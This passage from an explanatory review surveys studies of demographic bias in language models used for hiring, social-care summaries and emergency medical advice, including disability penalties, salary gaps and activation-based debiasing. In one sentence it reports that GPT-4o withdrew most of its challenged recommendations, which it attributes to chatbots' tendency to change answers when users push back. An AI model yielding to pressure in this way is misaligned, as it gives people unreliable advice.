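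Most name audits also can't show whether a model rewards one group or penalises the other. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) added a résumé without a name for comparison. A Gemini model scored one underqualified applicant lower with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. A DeepSeek model raised the score of another résumé only when it had a woman's name. An audit that only compared men with women would have found the gap in the second case, but not that the woman's name had raised the score.

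### Salaries

A model can favour women when it selects candidates and still suggest paying them less. To study salaries, Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 anonymous résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Work history, education and skills stayed the same across versions, while the name, title, pronouns and some descriptive phrases changed. The same candidate might be Mrs. Emily Walker, an "understanding" professional, in one version and Mr. Ryan Allen, a "technical" one, in another.

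Five models processed every version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert with fairness training. Most of the models were older or small, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average salary estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%, or $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences between ethnic groups varied much more from model to model.

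Because the male and female versions used different adjectives, the names alone might not explain the gap. The researchers therefore took 300 of the résumés and combined each gender's name, title and pronouns with each set of descriptions. For DeepSeek as an ordinary recruiter, the two effects were:

1.47% (name, title and pronouns) + 1.03% (descriptions) = 2.50%

The first part accounts for 59% of the total, compared with about a third of the gap for Llama and Mistral in the same role. Name, title and pronouns had no significant effect on GPT-4o-mini's estimates, so its gap came from the descriptions. For the senior expert, the name and pronouns significantly affected only Llama's estimates, while male-coded descriptions raised the salary for all four models in this experiment.

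Real applicants describe themselves differently, so the combined gap matters in practice. But a woman could remove part of it by replacing "understanding" with "technical", without changing her name. The descriptions also included phrases such as "business leader", which a recruiter could reasonably treat as relevant to pay.

DeepSeek-V3.1 favoured women by 2.12 points in the fourteen-model audit, while a DeepSeek model estimated lower salaries for them here. This may again reflect the difference between deciding and predicting. Keita and colleagues asked for a salary estimate, and American women do earn less than men on average, so a model that predicts market salaries will give women lower figures. An employer that used those estimates to set offers would then help cause the pay gap.

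Models also suggested lower pay for women when asked what to offer, so prediction can't be the full explanation. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models the role of a hiring manager and asked whether they would hire a candidate and at what total compensation. On average, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than otherwise identical men, but all except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less. The pay gap was less than three cents on the dollar across all industries combined. All the models date from about 2023, so their preference for hiring women is another sign that the change of direction did not happen neatly in 2024.

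### Attempts to remove hiring bias

The easiest remedy is to tell the model not to discriminate. When Tamkin and colleagues told Claude 2.0 that using protected characteristics was illegal, or that it should ignore them, the average discrimination score fell to about 0.15. The model's decisions still correlated at 0.92 with the originals, so it had not started giving everyone the same answer.

Later studies found this remedy unreliable. Karvonen and Marks found that similar instructions stopped working when the prompt described a real company. Gerszberg and colleagues tried a statement about diversity, equity and inclusion, and also tried asking the models for reasons, but neither consistently reduced bias. Asking for reasons also made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone.

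Removing identity cues helps if the file contains few of them. When Rozado deleted the line stating each person's gender but kept the names, the share of benefits going to women fell only from 56.4% to 54.1%. Removing the names as well would probably lower the share further, but other cues would remain.

Karvonen and Marks tried a different approach, changing the model's internal calculations. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for prompts about White people and for prompts about Black people. The difference between the two averages, a "race direction", shows how the numbers change with the race in the prompt. They found a gender direction the same way.

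Suppose the White prompts average +3 along the race direction and the Black prompts average −1. The midpoint is +1. While the model screens a résumé, the method moves every piece of text to that midpoint and leaves the other information as it was:

new numbers = old numbers − (position along the race direction − midpoint) × race direction

Text at +3 moves down by two and text at −1 moves up by two, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell them apart. The researchers applied the correction at every layer of four open models. Gaps in interview rates fell below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below one. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

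The correction also reduced the gap between graduates of historically Black colleges and others, even though the researchers had found the direction using different prompts that mentioned no such colleges. This suggests that the correction removes something more general than a reaction to particular names. But to use it, a firm needs access to the model's internal numbers, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give their customers. The researchers tested only Black and White candidates and two genders.

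Human review is a weak substitute. In an experiment that Kitahara and Yamaguchi describe, 528 people screened résumés with a simulated AI that preferred certain races. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time.

### Should a model favour marginalised applicants?

One view is that a model that favours Black and female names discriminates against White and male applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* argues that a screener fails the basic test of equal treatment if it systematically favours any group. The law supports this view, since Kline and colleagues note that an employer engages in disparate treatment if its decision depends on an applicant's perceived race. The White applicant who loses an interview did nothing to cause earlier discrimination, and may be poorer than the Black applicant who gets it.

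Others argue that such a preference can be fair when two candidates look equally good on paper. Bhargava and colleagues use equal treatment as their standard but acknowledge that some people may reject it, including supporters of affirmative action and followers of the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the worst off. A supporter could add that equal résumés don't always show equal ability. If employers contact Black applicants less often, a Black applicant may have had to be better to build the same work history.

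A preference at the screening stage could also offset discrimination later on. Suppose a model passes 50% of both White and Black applicants to human recruiters, who then contact 25% of the White ones and 23% of the Black ones. Overall, 12.5% of White applicants and 11.5% of Black applicants hear back. If the model passed 51% of Black applicants instead, the second figure would be:

0.51 × 0.23 ≈ 11.7%

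A one-point preference would therefore close about a quarter of the gap. The example is invented, but the preference and the recruiter gap are both about the size that audits have found.

The argument for correction supports a deliberate policy better than it supports what current models do. Kline and colleagues found that discrimination was concentrated in certain companies, but a model with a built-in preference applies it even at companies that treat applicants equally. The preference also varies between models, from nothing to several points, and it can grow or reverse with the wording of a careers page or advertisement. It may disappear when the applicant writes in African American English, and several studies find no such preference for disabled applicants.

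It is also unclear whether anyone chose this positive discrimination. Tamkin and colleagues speculate that the people who rated Claude's answers had different preferences from the typical American voter, or that training meant to counter racism and sexism had generalised too far. They take no side on whether positive discrimination is justified, and offer their prompts as a "dial" that companies and policymakers could use to control it. The later tests of such prompts show that they are not yet reliable.

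Rozado recommends hiding gender and ethnicity from the model while continuing to monitor results for each group. This would satisfy many people who want equal treatment, and the monitoring would show whether groups still fared differently. If they did, supporters of correcting unequal results would want to act even if the model had ignored race, while opponents would first want evidence that the process was unfair. A name audit can't resolve this disagreement because it doesn't measure any inequality in how people got their qualifications.

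## Why disabled applicants fare worse than other groups

A first name can suggest an applicant's race or sex, but not that she is deaf or has depression. Audits that vary only the name therefore miss disability, so researchers have to state a disability or hint at it elsewhere in the application. The most detailed evidence comes from Wang, Shen and Thaler, who found that the post-trained models they tested favoured women and Black candidates but penalised disabled ones.

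They covered 177 occupations, which account for nearly half of American employment, and used a government database of job requirements to generate 100 candidates for each. Résumés that reported a disability did not say which one. The researchers tested 20 post-trained models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and nine base models. These are the results for the post-trained models:

| Candidate | Log ratio | Chosen, compared with an otherwise identical rival |
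|---|---:|---:|
| Female | +0.119 | 13% more often |
| Black | +0.079 | 8% more often |
| Disabled | −0.066 | 6% less often |

If two candidates differ only in disability, a ratio of −0.066 means that the models pick the disabled one about 48 times in 100 and the other 52 times. A year of education was worth +0.122, so the penalty is equivalent to about half a year of education:

0.066 / 0.122 ≈ 0.54

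All 20 models favoured women and all but two favoured Black candidates, but some favoured disabled candidates while others penalised them, a difference the average does not show. A disabled applicant's chances may therefore depend on which model the firm uses.

Wang and colleagues also found no significant extra effect for any combination of the three traits, so their effects can be added. A disabled Black woman would have a log ratio of 0.119 + 0.079 − 0.066 = 0.132 against a white man without a disability, so the models would choose her about 14% more often. They would choose a disabled white man 6% less often.

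The penalty was larger in occupations that employ more disabled people. For a job with average pay and an average number of workers, it ranged from about 4% where disabled workers are rarest to 9% where they are most common. If the models were only copying who usually holds each job, the penalty should be smaller where disabled workers are more common.

### What post-training changed

To measure the effect of post-training, the researchers compared ten post-trained models with their own base models. They report that post-training amplified the advantage for women by 396%, a change of +0.101 in the log ratio. The original advantage must therefore have been:

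0.101 / 3.96 ≈ 0.0255

Adding the change gives about 0.126. The advantage became five times as large, but it started very small, at 2.6%, and ended at about 13%. The same calculation for all three groups gives:

| Candidate | Base model | Change | Post-trained model | Increase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Female | +0.0255 | +0.1008 | +0.1263 | 396% |
| Black | +0.0187 | +0.0773 | +0.0960 | 413% |
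| Disabled | −0.0345 | −0.0526 | −0.0871 | 152% |

Post-training made disabled candidates lose more often, but it also made disability less important relative to their qualifications. The disability penalty in these ten models rose from 3.4% before post-training to 8.3% after it. The base models chose almost at random, so they couldn't discriminate much against anyone. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification proportionally more than the weight of disability. A disabled candidate would have needed 1.6 more years of education to cancel out the penalty in the base models (0.0345 / 0.0214), but only 0.9 more years in the post-trained ones (0.0871 / 0.0967).

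This doesn't apply to gender and race, which gained weight slightly faster than any qualification.

Other comparisons of base and post-trained models found smaller changes. In *Monocultural Biases* (2026), post-training made models only about 1.1% to 1.5% more likely to call back Black and female applicants, and worsened the treatment of older applicants. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) scored the expertise in models' answers to prompts that named a demographic group and an occupation. Post-training generally raised the scores but left the order of the groups much the same. The large shift that Wang and colleagues found may therefore be partly specific to choosing between two candidates.

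### Credit for skills and penalties for missing information

Wang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that economists have also found in human employers. The first is that models give candidates from marginalised groups more credit for the same skills. An employer might reason that these candidates had to be better than others to get as far.

Post-training increased this extra credit for skills by similar amounts for all three groups. It also gave women and Black candidates more credit for work experience, but it did not do so for disabled candidates. For a candidate with average qualifications, the total gain in the log ratio was 0.140 for women, 0.061 for Black candidates and 0.037 for disabled candidates.

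The second mechanism appears when information is missing. Résumés without work experience also lacked the skill descriptions that would have appeared under each job. Employers who know little about a person sometimes fall back on low expectations of the person's group, which economists call statistical discrimination. The post-trained models behaved similarly, choosing disabled candidates about 7% less often when they had work experience and about 11% less often when they had none.

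Post-training added penalties of this kind for all three groups: −0.067 for women, −0.054 for Black candidates and −0.072 for disabled candidates. The last is again the largest, but each figure has a standard error of about 0.02, so the order could easily be due to chance.

These two mechanisms can't produce the disability penalty by themselves. Most candidates had some experience, so the second mechanism cost disabled candidates only 0.015 on average, which is less than the 0.037 they gained from the first. The rest comes from a flat deduction of 0.091 for reporting a disability, whatever the candidate's qualifications:

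−0.091 + 0.037 = −0.054

This is almost exactly the total change that post-training caused. Neither women nor Black candidates had a flat deduction distinguishable from zero. The estimate for disabled candidates is imprecise and only marginally significant, but it suggests that the models mostly penalise the disability itself, and that good credentials only partly make up for it.

### The search for a cause

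Wang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the post-training data of Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data are fully public. They had other models sort 110,295 safety examples, which teach the model how to handle sensitive or harmful requests. Disability came up in 4.6% of them, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race.

The gap was wider in examples about how people see or treat a group. Disability had 22% fewer of these examples than gender and 33% fewer than race. For examples that argued for a group's equality, disability had 34% fewer than gender and 40% fewer than race.

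The researchers also examined the internal calculations of the larger Olmo 3 model, which processes text in a series of layers. They changed one candidate's label, for example from "no disability" to "disability", and measured how far this moved the numbers in each layer towards choosing that candidate. By the final layer, post-training had shifted the label's effect towards choosing Black candidates by 0.440 and women by 0.267, but away from choosing disabled candidates by 0.083.

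The researchers varied the labels independently of the qualifications, so the labels themselves caused the differences in choices. The comparison of matched models also shows that post-training changed the effect of the labels, although one of the ten pairs matched Llama 3.3 with a base model from the slightly earlier Llama 3.1. Post-training combines many datasets and methods, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the change.

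The link to the training data is only a correlation across three groups in one dataset, and the safety examples make up about 5% of that dataset. The internal measurements confirm that the model treats the labels differently, but they add little about why, because the final layer directly determines the model's choice. Because the data are public, other researchers could test the link directly by post-training the Olmo 3 base model again with more examples about disability and checking whether the penalty shrinks.

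Still, the explanation is plausible, and it fits Törnberg's suggestion that developers correct the biases that auditors check. Disability was as explicit as race on the résumés, so a hidden cue can't explain the penalty. Disability has had less attention in general. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 did not cover it, and disabled Americans got comparable protection only in 1990. Researchers have also run far fewer hiring experiments on disability than on race or gender.

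### Comparison with human employers

Human employers seem to penalise disabled applicants much more heavily. Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert (2021), in *The State of Hiring Discrimination*, combined 306 correspondence experiments with more than 900,000 fictitious applications. Wang and colleagues compared the results with their own averages for post-trained models, which they calculated here by giving each model's estimate its own weight:

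| Applicant | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Female | +4% | +13% |
| Black | −32% | +9% |
| Disabled | −41% | −6% |

The racial gap reverses, as it does for most recent models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, which indicated race through names instead of stating it. The disability penalty is much smaller for models but doesn't disappear.

The two columns measure slightly different things, because an employer can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to choose exactly one. The human figures also come from many countries, and American ones tend to be lower. For example, disclosing a disability reduced employers' interest by 26% in one American experiment, and Kline and colleagues found a racial gap of 9%.

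The human studies also named particular disabilities, usually in a cover letter. IZA World of Labor's *Hiring discrimination across vulnerable groups* gives a penalty of 46% for physical disabilities such as blindness and 38% for mental ones such as autism or past depression. It warns that these figures may be too high because, although the researchers tried to pick jobs that the disability would not affect, an advertisement may leave out a requirement the employer knows about. The models in Wang and colleagues' study were told only that the candidate reported a disability, and might react more strongly to a specific one.

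### Specific disabilities and indirect cues

Few disabled applicants state their disability outright on a résumé, but many list an award or membership that reveals it. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, tested such cues on GPT-4. They took the CV of one of the researchers, a disabled graduate student in computer science, and made a second version by adding a leadership award, a scholarship, a panel appearance and a student organisation, all related to disability.

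The longer CV had everything in the original and more, so it should have won every time. GPT-4 ranked it first in only 15 of 60 trials. The researchers then made a custom version of GPT-4 with instructions about inclusion and disability justice, which did better:

| Disability mentioned | First place, GPT-4 | First place, custom version |
|---|---:|---:|
| "Disability" in general | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
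| Blindness | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Depression | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Cerebral palsy | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Deafness | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Autism | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

In a separate check, adding awards unrelated to disability did not lower the ranking, so the length of the CV wasn't the problem. In its explanations, GPT-4 often described the disabled candidate's research as narrow, or as focused on diversity, although the research was the same in both versions. It used "commendable" only for the disabled candidate, usually just before a criticism.

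This was a small study of one CV and one job. The improvement from the custom instructions was statistically significant only for disability in general and for deafness. But the differences between disabilities suggest that a single figure such as 6% could hide much larger penalties for some people.

In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias* (2025), Kamruzzaman and Kim tested the effect of the disability question found on many application forms. They gave five small models three candidates with the same name, race, gender and qualifications. One disclosed a current or past disability, one said he had never had a disability, and one declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. The candidate who declined to answer did slightly better than the one who disclosed a disability with two models, but worse with GPT-4o-mini.

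Mistral 7B's explanation for one choice was that the candidate had built a career "without needing accommodations". That would be a poor reason for a human recruiter too, although models' stated reasons are not a reliable guide to how they decide.

The test shows the direction of the bias better than its size. The candidates were identical apart from disability status, and the models had to pick one, so even a slight preference could settle every decision. *Beyond the Name* found that the format and candidate order of forced choices could produce an apparent selection-rate ratio of 0.39 without genuine bias, although Kamruzzaman and Kim did shuffle the order. The problem is smaller in the study by Wang and colleagues, where the candidates differed in their qualifications and position had no significant effect.

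A model can also stereotype disabled candidates without rejecting them. Phutane, Jung and colleagues (*ABLEIST*, 2025) had six models write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate. They checked the conversations for eight kinds of representational harm, such as doubting a disabled person's independence or praising the person as an inspiration. At least one appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% when the prompt gave no identity. Commercial toxicity filters flagged none of them.

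Some of the conversations were set in India and named the candidate's caste. Models were more likely to value disabled Dalit candidates mainly for diversity than disabled Brahmin ones. (Dalits are at the bottom of the caste hierarchy, and Brahmins are at the top.)

The rate is also high when no identity is stated, which suggests that the 99.7% figure partly reflects how broad the categories are. One category covers the idea that technology lets a person overcome a disability, with the example "with the right tools, they can be just as productive as anyone else." That sentence is condescending if nobody has questioned the candidate's productivity, but an employer who plans to provide a screen reader has to discuss tools at some point.

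### When equal treatment isn't enough

Kamruzzaman and Kim think a model should be neutral about disability when candidates have the same qualifications. This seems right for their test, where disability gave no reason to prefer any candidate. But equal treatment can be unfair when a barrier has affected an applicant's qualifications or their chance to show them.

American law recognises this through the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990, which requires reasonable accommodation, meaning changes to a job or application process that let a disabled person do the work or compete for it. In January 2025, the federal government removed its 2022 guidance on AI in hiring, but the anti-discrimination laws did not change, as Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* points out.

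A blind applicant may get a low score on a timed online test because the test doesn't work properly with her screen reader, the software that reads a page aloud. If the model applies the same cutoff to everyone, it treats her like the other applicants, even though her score is a poor measure of how well she could do the job.

Some disabled applicants cannot submit a résumé, so audits of résumé scores miss them. *AI-Mediated Hiring and the Job Search of Blind and Low-Vision Individuals* (Imteyaz, Liang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which only 28% of blind and low-vision job seekers could complete applications on their own. It also cites evidence that hiring tools misread employment gaps, which some disabled people have because of medical treatment. The 17 job seekers interviewed for the paper reported that AI hiring systems misrepresented their professional identities.

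A model needs information about a disability to make allowances for it, but the audits show that this information can count against the applicant. Having to accommodate a disability can also make human employers less willing to hire. Some economists have found that the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 did not improve disabled people's employment, or even reduced it, partly because employers expected accommodations to be expensive.

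A model may also make the wrong allowances for a disability. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (Wohn, Çarık and colleagues, 2026) tested six models' advice on everyday dilemmas, with and without a statement that the user was autistic. In scenarios such as whether to join colleagues for drinks after a tiring day, Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining the invitation 74.4% of the time if the user disclosed autism, and 15.5% of the time otherwise.

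Wohn and colleagues showed examples of such advice to 11 autistic adults. Some found it supportive, while others found it infantilising or worried that it would keep people from having a social life. Giving autistic users the same advice as everyone else would not have suited all of them either, since some disclose their autism to get more relevant answers. A diagnosis was a poor guide to what a particular user wanted, and asking the user would have been better.

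A firm could partly avoid this problem by having a person, rather than the screening model, handle requests for accommodation. That person would tell the model only what to disregard, such as a test score or a gap in employment, so the model would not need the diagnosis. This would not help applicants who are afraid to ask for accommodation, and other details in the file might still reveal the disability.

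An ordinary correspondence audit can't show whether a model makes allowances for an inaccessible test, just as it can't detect an unfair rule about career gaps. Researchers would need to give the model an applicant's low score with a note that the test didn't work with her screen reader, and then check whether the model discounted the score. They could compare the result with that of an applicant whose test failed because of a power cut. If the model discounted the score only for the power cut, it would fail even the standard of equal treatment.

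## Care records and emergency patients described differently by group

Councils give care to people whose records show that they need it, such as older people who need help with washing and dressing. A language model that makes someone's problems sound milder could therefore reduce the care that person gets, even if the description is flattering. In hiring, by contrast, an applicant may do better by leaving a disability off the form.

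Health and care staff use language models to summarise long records, then make decisions about care themselves. A model can also recommend a test or treatment directly. Researchers have found differences between groups in both uses, though the size of these differences varies a lot from model to model.

### Summaries of 617 people's needs

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London council, where social workers had written a short description of each person's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman selected 617 of these descriptions, each 200 to 500 words long. The people described were 82.5 years old on average, and 361 of them were women.

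Rickman used Llama 3 to correct the spelling in each portrait and then to write a second version with only the gender changed, so that Mrs Smith became Mr Smith. Rickman excluded pairs whose sentences differed in length, as well as portraits that would make no sense for the other gender, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

Four models then summarised both versions at six different length settings. Two of the models, Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. The other two, BART and T5, date from 2019 and served as a benchmark. The total was:

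617 people × 2 genders × 4 models × 6 lengths = 29,616 summaries

That makes 14,808 pairs. LSE's press release, *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025), mistakenly gives the number as 29,616, and news reports repeated the error.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant gender difference in tone, topics or wording. Gemma's differed in all three. These are some of the counts from Gemma's 3,702 summaries for each gender:

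| Word or topic | Women's summaries | Men's summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| "disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |
| Physical-health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental-health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

"Text" is on the list because Gemma often began a woman's summary by describing the document ("The text describes...") where it began a man's by describing him. "Complex" usually came before "medical history". "Despite" tended to introduce a statement that a woman was managing well.

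One pair of summaries describes an 84-year-old living alone. The man's summary mentions "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". The woman's reads, "Despite her limitations, she is independent and able to maintain her personal care." In another pair, the man's summary lists delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's refers to "subsequent health complications".

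Differences like the last one arose mostly because Gemma left out the woman's illnesses, rather than because it invented the man's. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases in which any of the four models had added a condition that was not in the record.

These pairs are among the clearest examples, and a single pair proves little. Gemma's word choice is partly random, so two summaries of the same woman would also differ. The evidence is in the totals, which show a fairly modest difference. "Unable" appeared about 10 times per 100 summaries of men and 7.5 times per 100 summaries of women. Terms for physical health were 4.7% more common for men, and terms for mental health were 8.1% more common. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, because Rickman found much the same pattern in about 400 invented case notes.

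A difference in wording can still matter to one person when it is too rare to be statistically significant. BART's summary for one woman ended with the statement that she "continues to make unwise decisions about her care needs", which was missing from the man's summary. BART used "unwise" 12 times for women and five times for men, a difference that could easily be chance. But a social worker who reads that statement about a client cannot know that the model would have left it out for a man.

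### From a milder summary to less care

Two programs that rate the tone of text both scored Gemma's summaries as more negative for men. In a job application, that would be bad news for men. In social care it may help them, because a description full of problems is also a description of need. Representational and allocational harm can therefore point in opposite directions, and a developer who tried to make every description equally positive could make the allocation of care worse. (The tone scores are weak evidence in any case. The two programs hardly agreed with each other, with a correlation of 0.09.)

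Under the Care Act 2014 eligibility rules in England, someone who needs assistance with tasks such as washing, dressing or preparing food counts as unable to do them. In one of Rickman's pairs, the man is "unable to meet his needs at home", while the woman "requires assistance with daily living activities". A social worker who applies the rules carefully should treat the two alike, but a manager who skims summaries to decide whom to visit first might not.

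Missing facts are harder for a reader to correct than mild wording such as "requires assistance", whose meaning the reader can work out. If a summary mentions only "health complications", the reader can't tell that they included delirium without opening the full record, which the summary is meant to make unnecessary.

Rickman did not measure whether any of this happens. No social worker read the summaries, and the study has no data on who received care. Most clients are assessed in person, which should correct some false impressions, though Rickman thinks expecting it to correct them all would be optimistic. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test the effect by giving social workers the male or female version of each summary at random, then asking how urgent the case is and how many hours of care the person needs. It should include summaries written by people, since social workers may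 also understate women's needs, and Rickman had no human summaries to compare.

LSE reports that more than half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which models. People outside the councils don't seem to know how many use Gemma. Google said its teams would examine the findings, according to Digital Health's *AI used by local authorities may introduce gender bias in care* (2025). Technology Magazine's *Gender Biases in Google's AI Compromise Healthcare, LSE Says* reports that Google also pointed out that Rickman had tested the first generation of Gemma, although the third was current when the study came out.

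Google's point is fair, since results for one model often don't carry over to the next. But Google gives no evidence that the newer Gemma is better, and a council may keep using an old model for years. Llama 3 came out in the same year as the first Gemma and showed no difference, so the problem was avoidable even then. Rickman published the code for the tests, so a council could run them on whichever model it uses. Rickman wants regulators to require such testing.

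### Emergency cases with 32 versions of the patient

When a model makes the recommendation itself, researchers can compare its answers directly. The largest such study comes from the Mount Sinai health system in New York. An early version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), tested nine models on 500 invented emergency cases. An enlarged version, published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, covered 1,000 cases and more than 1.7 million answers.

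TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* describes a test of language models on 1,000 emergency cases, half real and half invented. Each case had 32 versions with the same symptoms. The control version left out the patient's identity, and the other 31 added a label, such as Black, high-income, transgender or unhoused. The models had to decide how urgent the case was, which tests to run, whether to admit the patient and whether the patient needed a mental-health assessment.

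Healthcare Innovation's *LLMs Demonstrate Biases in Mount Sinai Research Study* (2025) reports that models recommended urgent care, invasive treatment or a mental-health assessment more often for patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models also recommended more CT and MRI scans for high-income patients, while often recommending basic tests or none for low- and middle-income patients. These differences remained statistically significant after correction for the large number of comparisons.

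The early version gives more detail about each model. Its bias score is the average distance between the labelled groups and the control, with all answers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a model recommends a mental-health assessment for 10% of control patients, 40% of homeless patients and 5% of Asian patients. Its score for those two groups would be:

(|40 − 10| + |5 − 10|) / 2 = 17.5

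These are the scores for five of the nine models:

| Model | Urgency | Tests | Admission | Mental health |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 22.2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |

Mental-health referrals account for most of the bias. The other scores are small and may be partly noise. The score measures the size of each difference but not its direction, so random variation can only raise it, and Omar and colleagues did not repeat their prompts to see how much answers to the same prompt varied.

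The average can be small even when the difference for one group is large. Qwen 2 72B's average score for tests was only 1.2, but it rated high-income patients 0.22 higher than the control on a four-step scale from no tests to a CT or MRI scan. That is equivalent to moving about one in five high-income patients up a step, such as from an X-ray to a CT scan.

Omar and colleagues correctly conclude that all the models were biased, whatever their size and whether or not they were open source. But Qwen 2 72B's mental-health score was 11 times that of Gemma 2 9B, so a hospital's choice of model would matter a great deal. Gemma 2 is the generation after the one Rickman tested, so the 9B model's low score slightly supports Google's reply, although the larger Gemma 2 model scored 11.4 and the task differed from Rickman's.

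### Six or seven times more often than what?

The study's most quoted finding is that models recommended mental-health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times as often as doctors judged to be clinically indicated. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) restates this as a comparison with other groups of patients, which is a different claim.

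An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose doctors would refer 5 of 100 patients. A model refers 15 of the same patients when their identity is not stated, and 32 when each is labelled transgender:

32 / 5 = 6.4

32 / 15 ≈ 2.1

The model refers transgender patients 6.4 times as often as doctors would, partly because it refers too many patients in general. Labelling a patient as transgender roughly doubles the model's referral rate compared with the unlabelled control. The published study used both comparisons. The first measures how many referrals are unnecessary, and the second measures how many are due to the patient's identity.

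The early version describes five cases in which at least five of the nine models changed their answer because of a label. In one, a 45-year-old had back pain after lifting a heavy box. The models did not recommend a mental-health assessment in the control version, but did when the patient was described as gay, bisexual, non-binary or transgender. Two doctors found no clinical reason for the assessment.

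The models also recommended an assessment when that patient was heterosexual, as they did in three of the other four cases. Emergency notes seldom mention a patient's sexuality unless it is relevant, so a model may treat any mention of it as a clue. This can't be the whole explanation, because Omar and colleagues report that LGBTQIA+ patients still got these recommendations about 32% more often than heterosexual ones. Still, a comparison with an unlabelled patient overstates the effect of being gay rather than straight.

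Omar and colleagues also questioned GPT-4o about 40 of these recommendations, and it withdrew 24. It had often defended the recommendations on the grounds that the patient's group was more vulnerable to mental illness. The withdrawals are weak evidence that GPT-4o could recognise its own bias, since chatbots tend to change their answers when a user challenges them.

### When identity should affect treatment

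Differences between groups are harder to judge in medicine than in a hiring audit, because some facts about a patient's identity are also facts about health. A homeless patient with pneumonia has nowhere to recover, so a doctor may reasonably admit him and send home a patient who has the same symptoms and a place to live. Depression is more common among homeless and LGBTQIA+ people, and Omar and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference in mental-health referrals. They object to the size of the difference, and to referrals for patients with no relevant symptoms. A doctor who sees "mental-health assessment" beside a report of chest pain may take the pain less seriously.

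The income difference is harder to justify. Income may affect whether a patient can pay for a scan, but not whether the scan would find anything. More scans are not always better, because a CT scan involves radiation and may reveal harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. Rich patients may be getting scans they don't need while poor patients miss necessary ones, and we can't determine from the study's design how often each happens.

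The same uncertainty applies to race. In the early version, models rated Black patients as more urgent by less than two points out of 100. If the control's ratings were right, a few Black patients would go ahead of people who were equally ill. If the control's ratings were too low, the ratings for Black patients were more accurate. An audit of job offers doesn't have this problem, because almost every applicant wants the offer.

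In *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models*, Chang, Srivathsa and colleagues (2025) decided beforehand where identity should matter. They worked with clinicians who specialise in LGBTQIA+ health to write 17 pairs of prompts, one with an identity term and one without, and four single prompts. A lesbian needs cervical screening on the same schedule as any other woman, so a model that tells her to skip it is wrong. A gay man with a two-day cough should get the same list of likely causes as a straight man. But a bisexual man who has had unprotected sex with a woman may need advice about an antibiotic that researchers have tested mainly in men who have sex with men, so a model that ignores his identity could be wrong.

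Medically trained reviewers judged answers from four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku. They found 43% to 62% of answers inappropriate when the prompt mentioned an LGBTQIA+ identity, and 47% to 65% when it did not. Most of the failures were medical errors, which occurred with both kinds of prompt. But the reviewers found more severe bias when the prompt mentioned an identity, a difference these percentages do not show.

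Chang and colleagues also criticise earlier studies, including the one in *Nature Medicine*, for putting the label at the start of the case, as in "a 45-year-old lesbian patient". Models can give too much weight to whatever comes first. In a real record, a patient's sexuality is more likely to appear further down, in the social history, unless the doctor thinks it is relevant. The Mount Sinai figures may therefore be higher than a hospital would see with its own notes.

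### Pain relief for dying patients

Palliative care, which aims to relieve suffering in serious illness, has a history of unequal treatment. For *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2026) wrote 84 pairs of questions. The two questions in each pair differed only in the patient's ethnicity, age or diagnosis. Three palliative-care doctors compared GPT-4o's two answers to each pair. In 26% of their ratings, they judged the answers to be biased, most often because of a risk that the patient would not get a treatment.

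One pair of questions was about whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, who was White in one version and Hispanic in the other. GPT-4o's answer was yes both times. The answer for the White patient went on to cover starting doses and side effects, while the advice for the Hispanic patient was to consider cultural factors and address fears of addiction. All three doctors called this stereotyping, and two saw a risk that the Hispanic patient would not get the drug.

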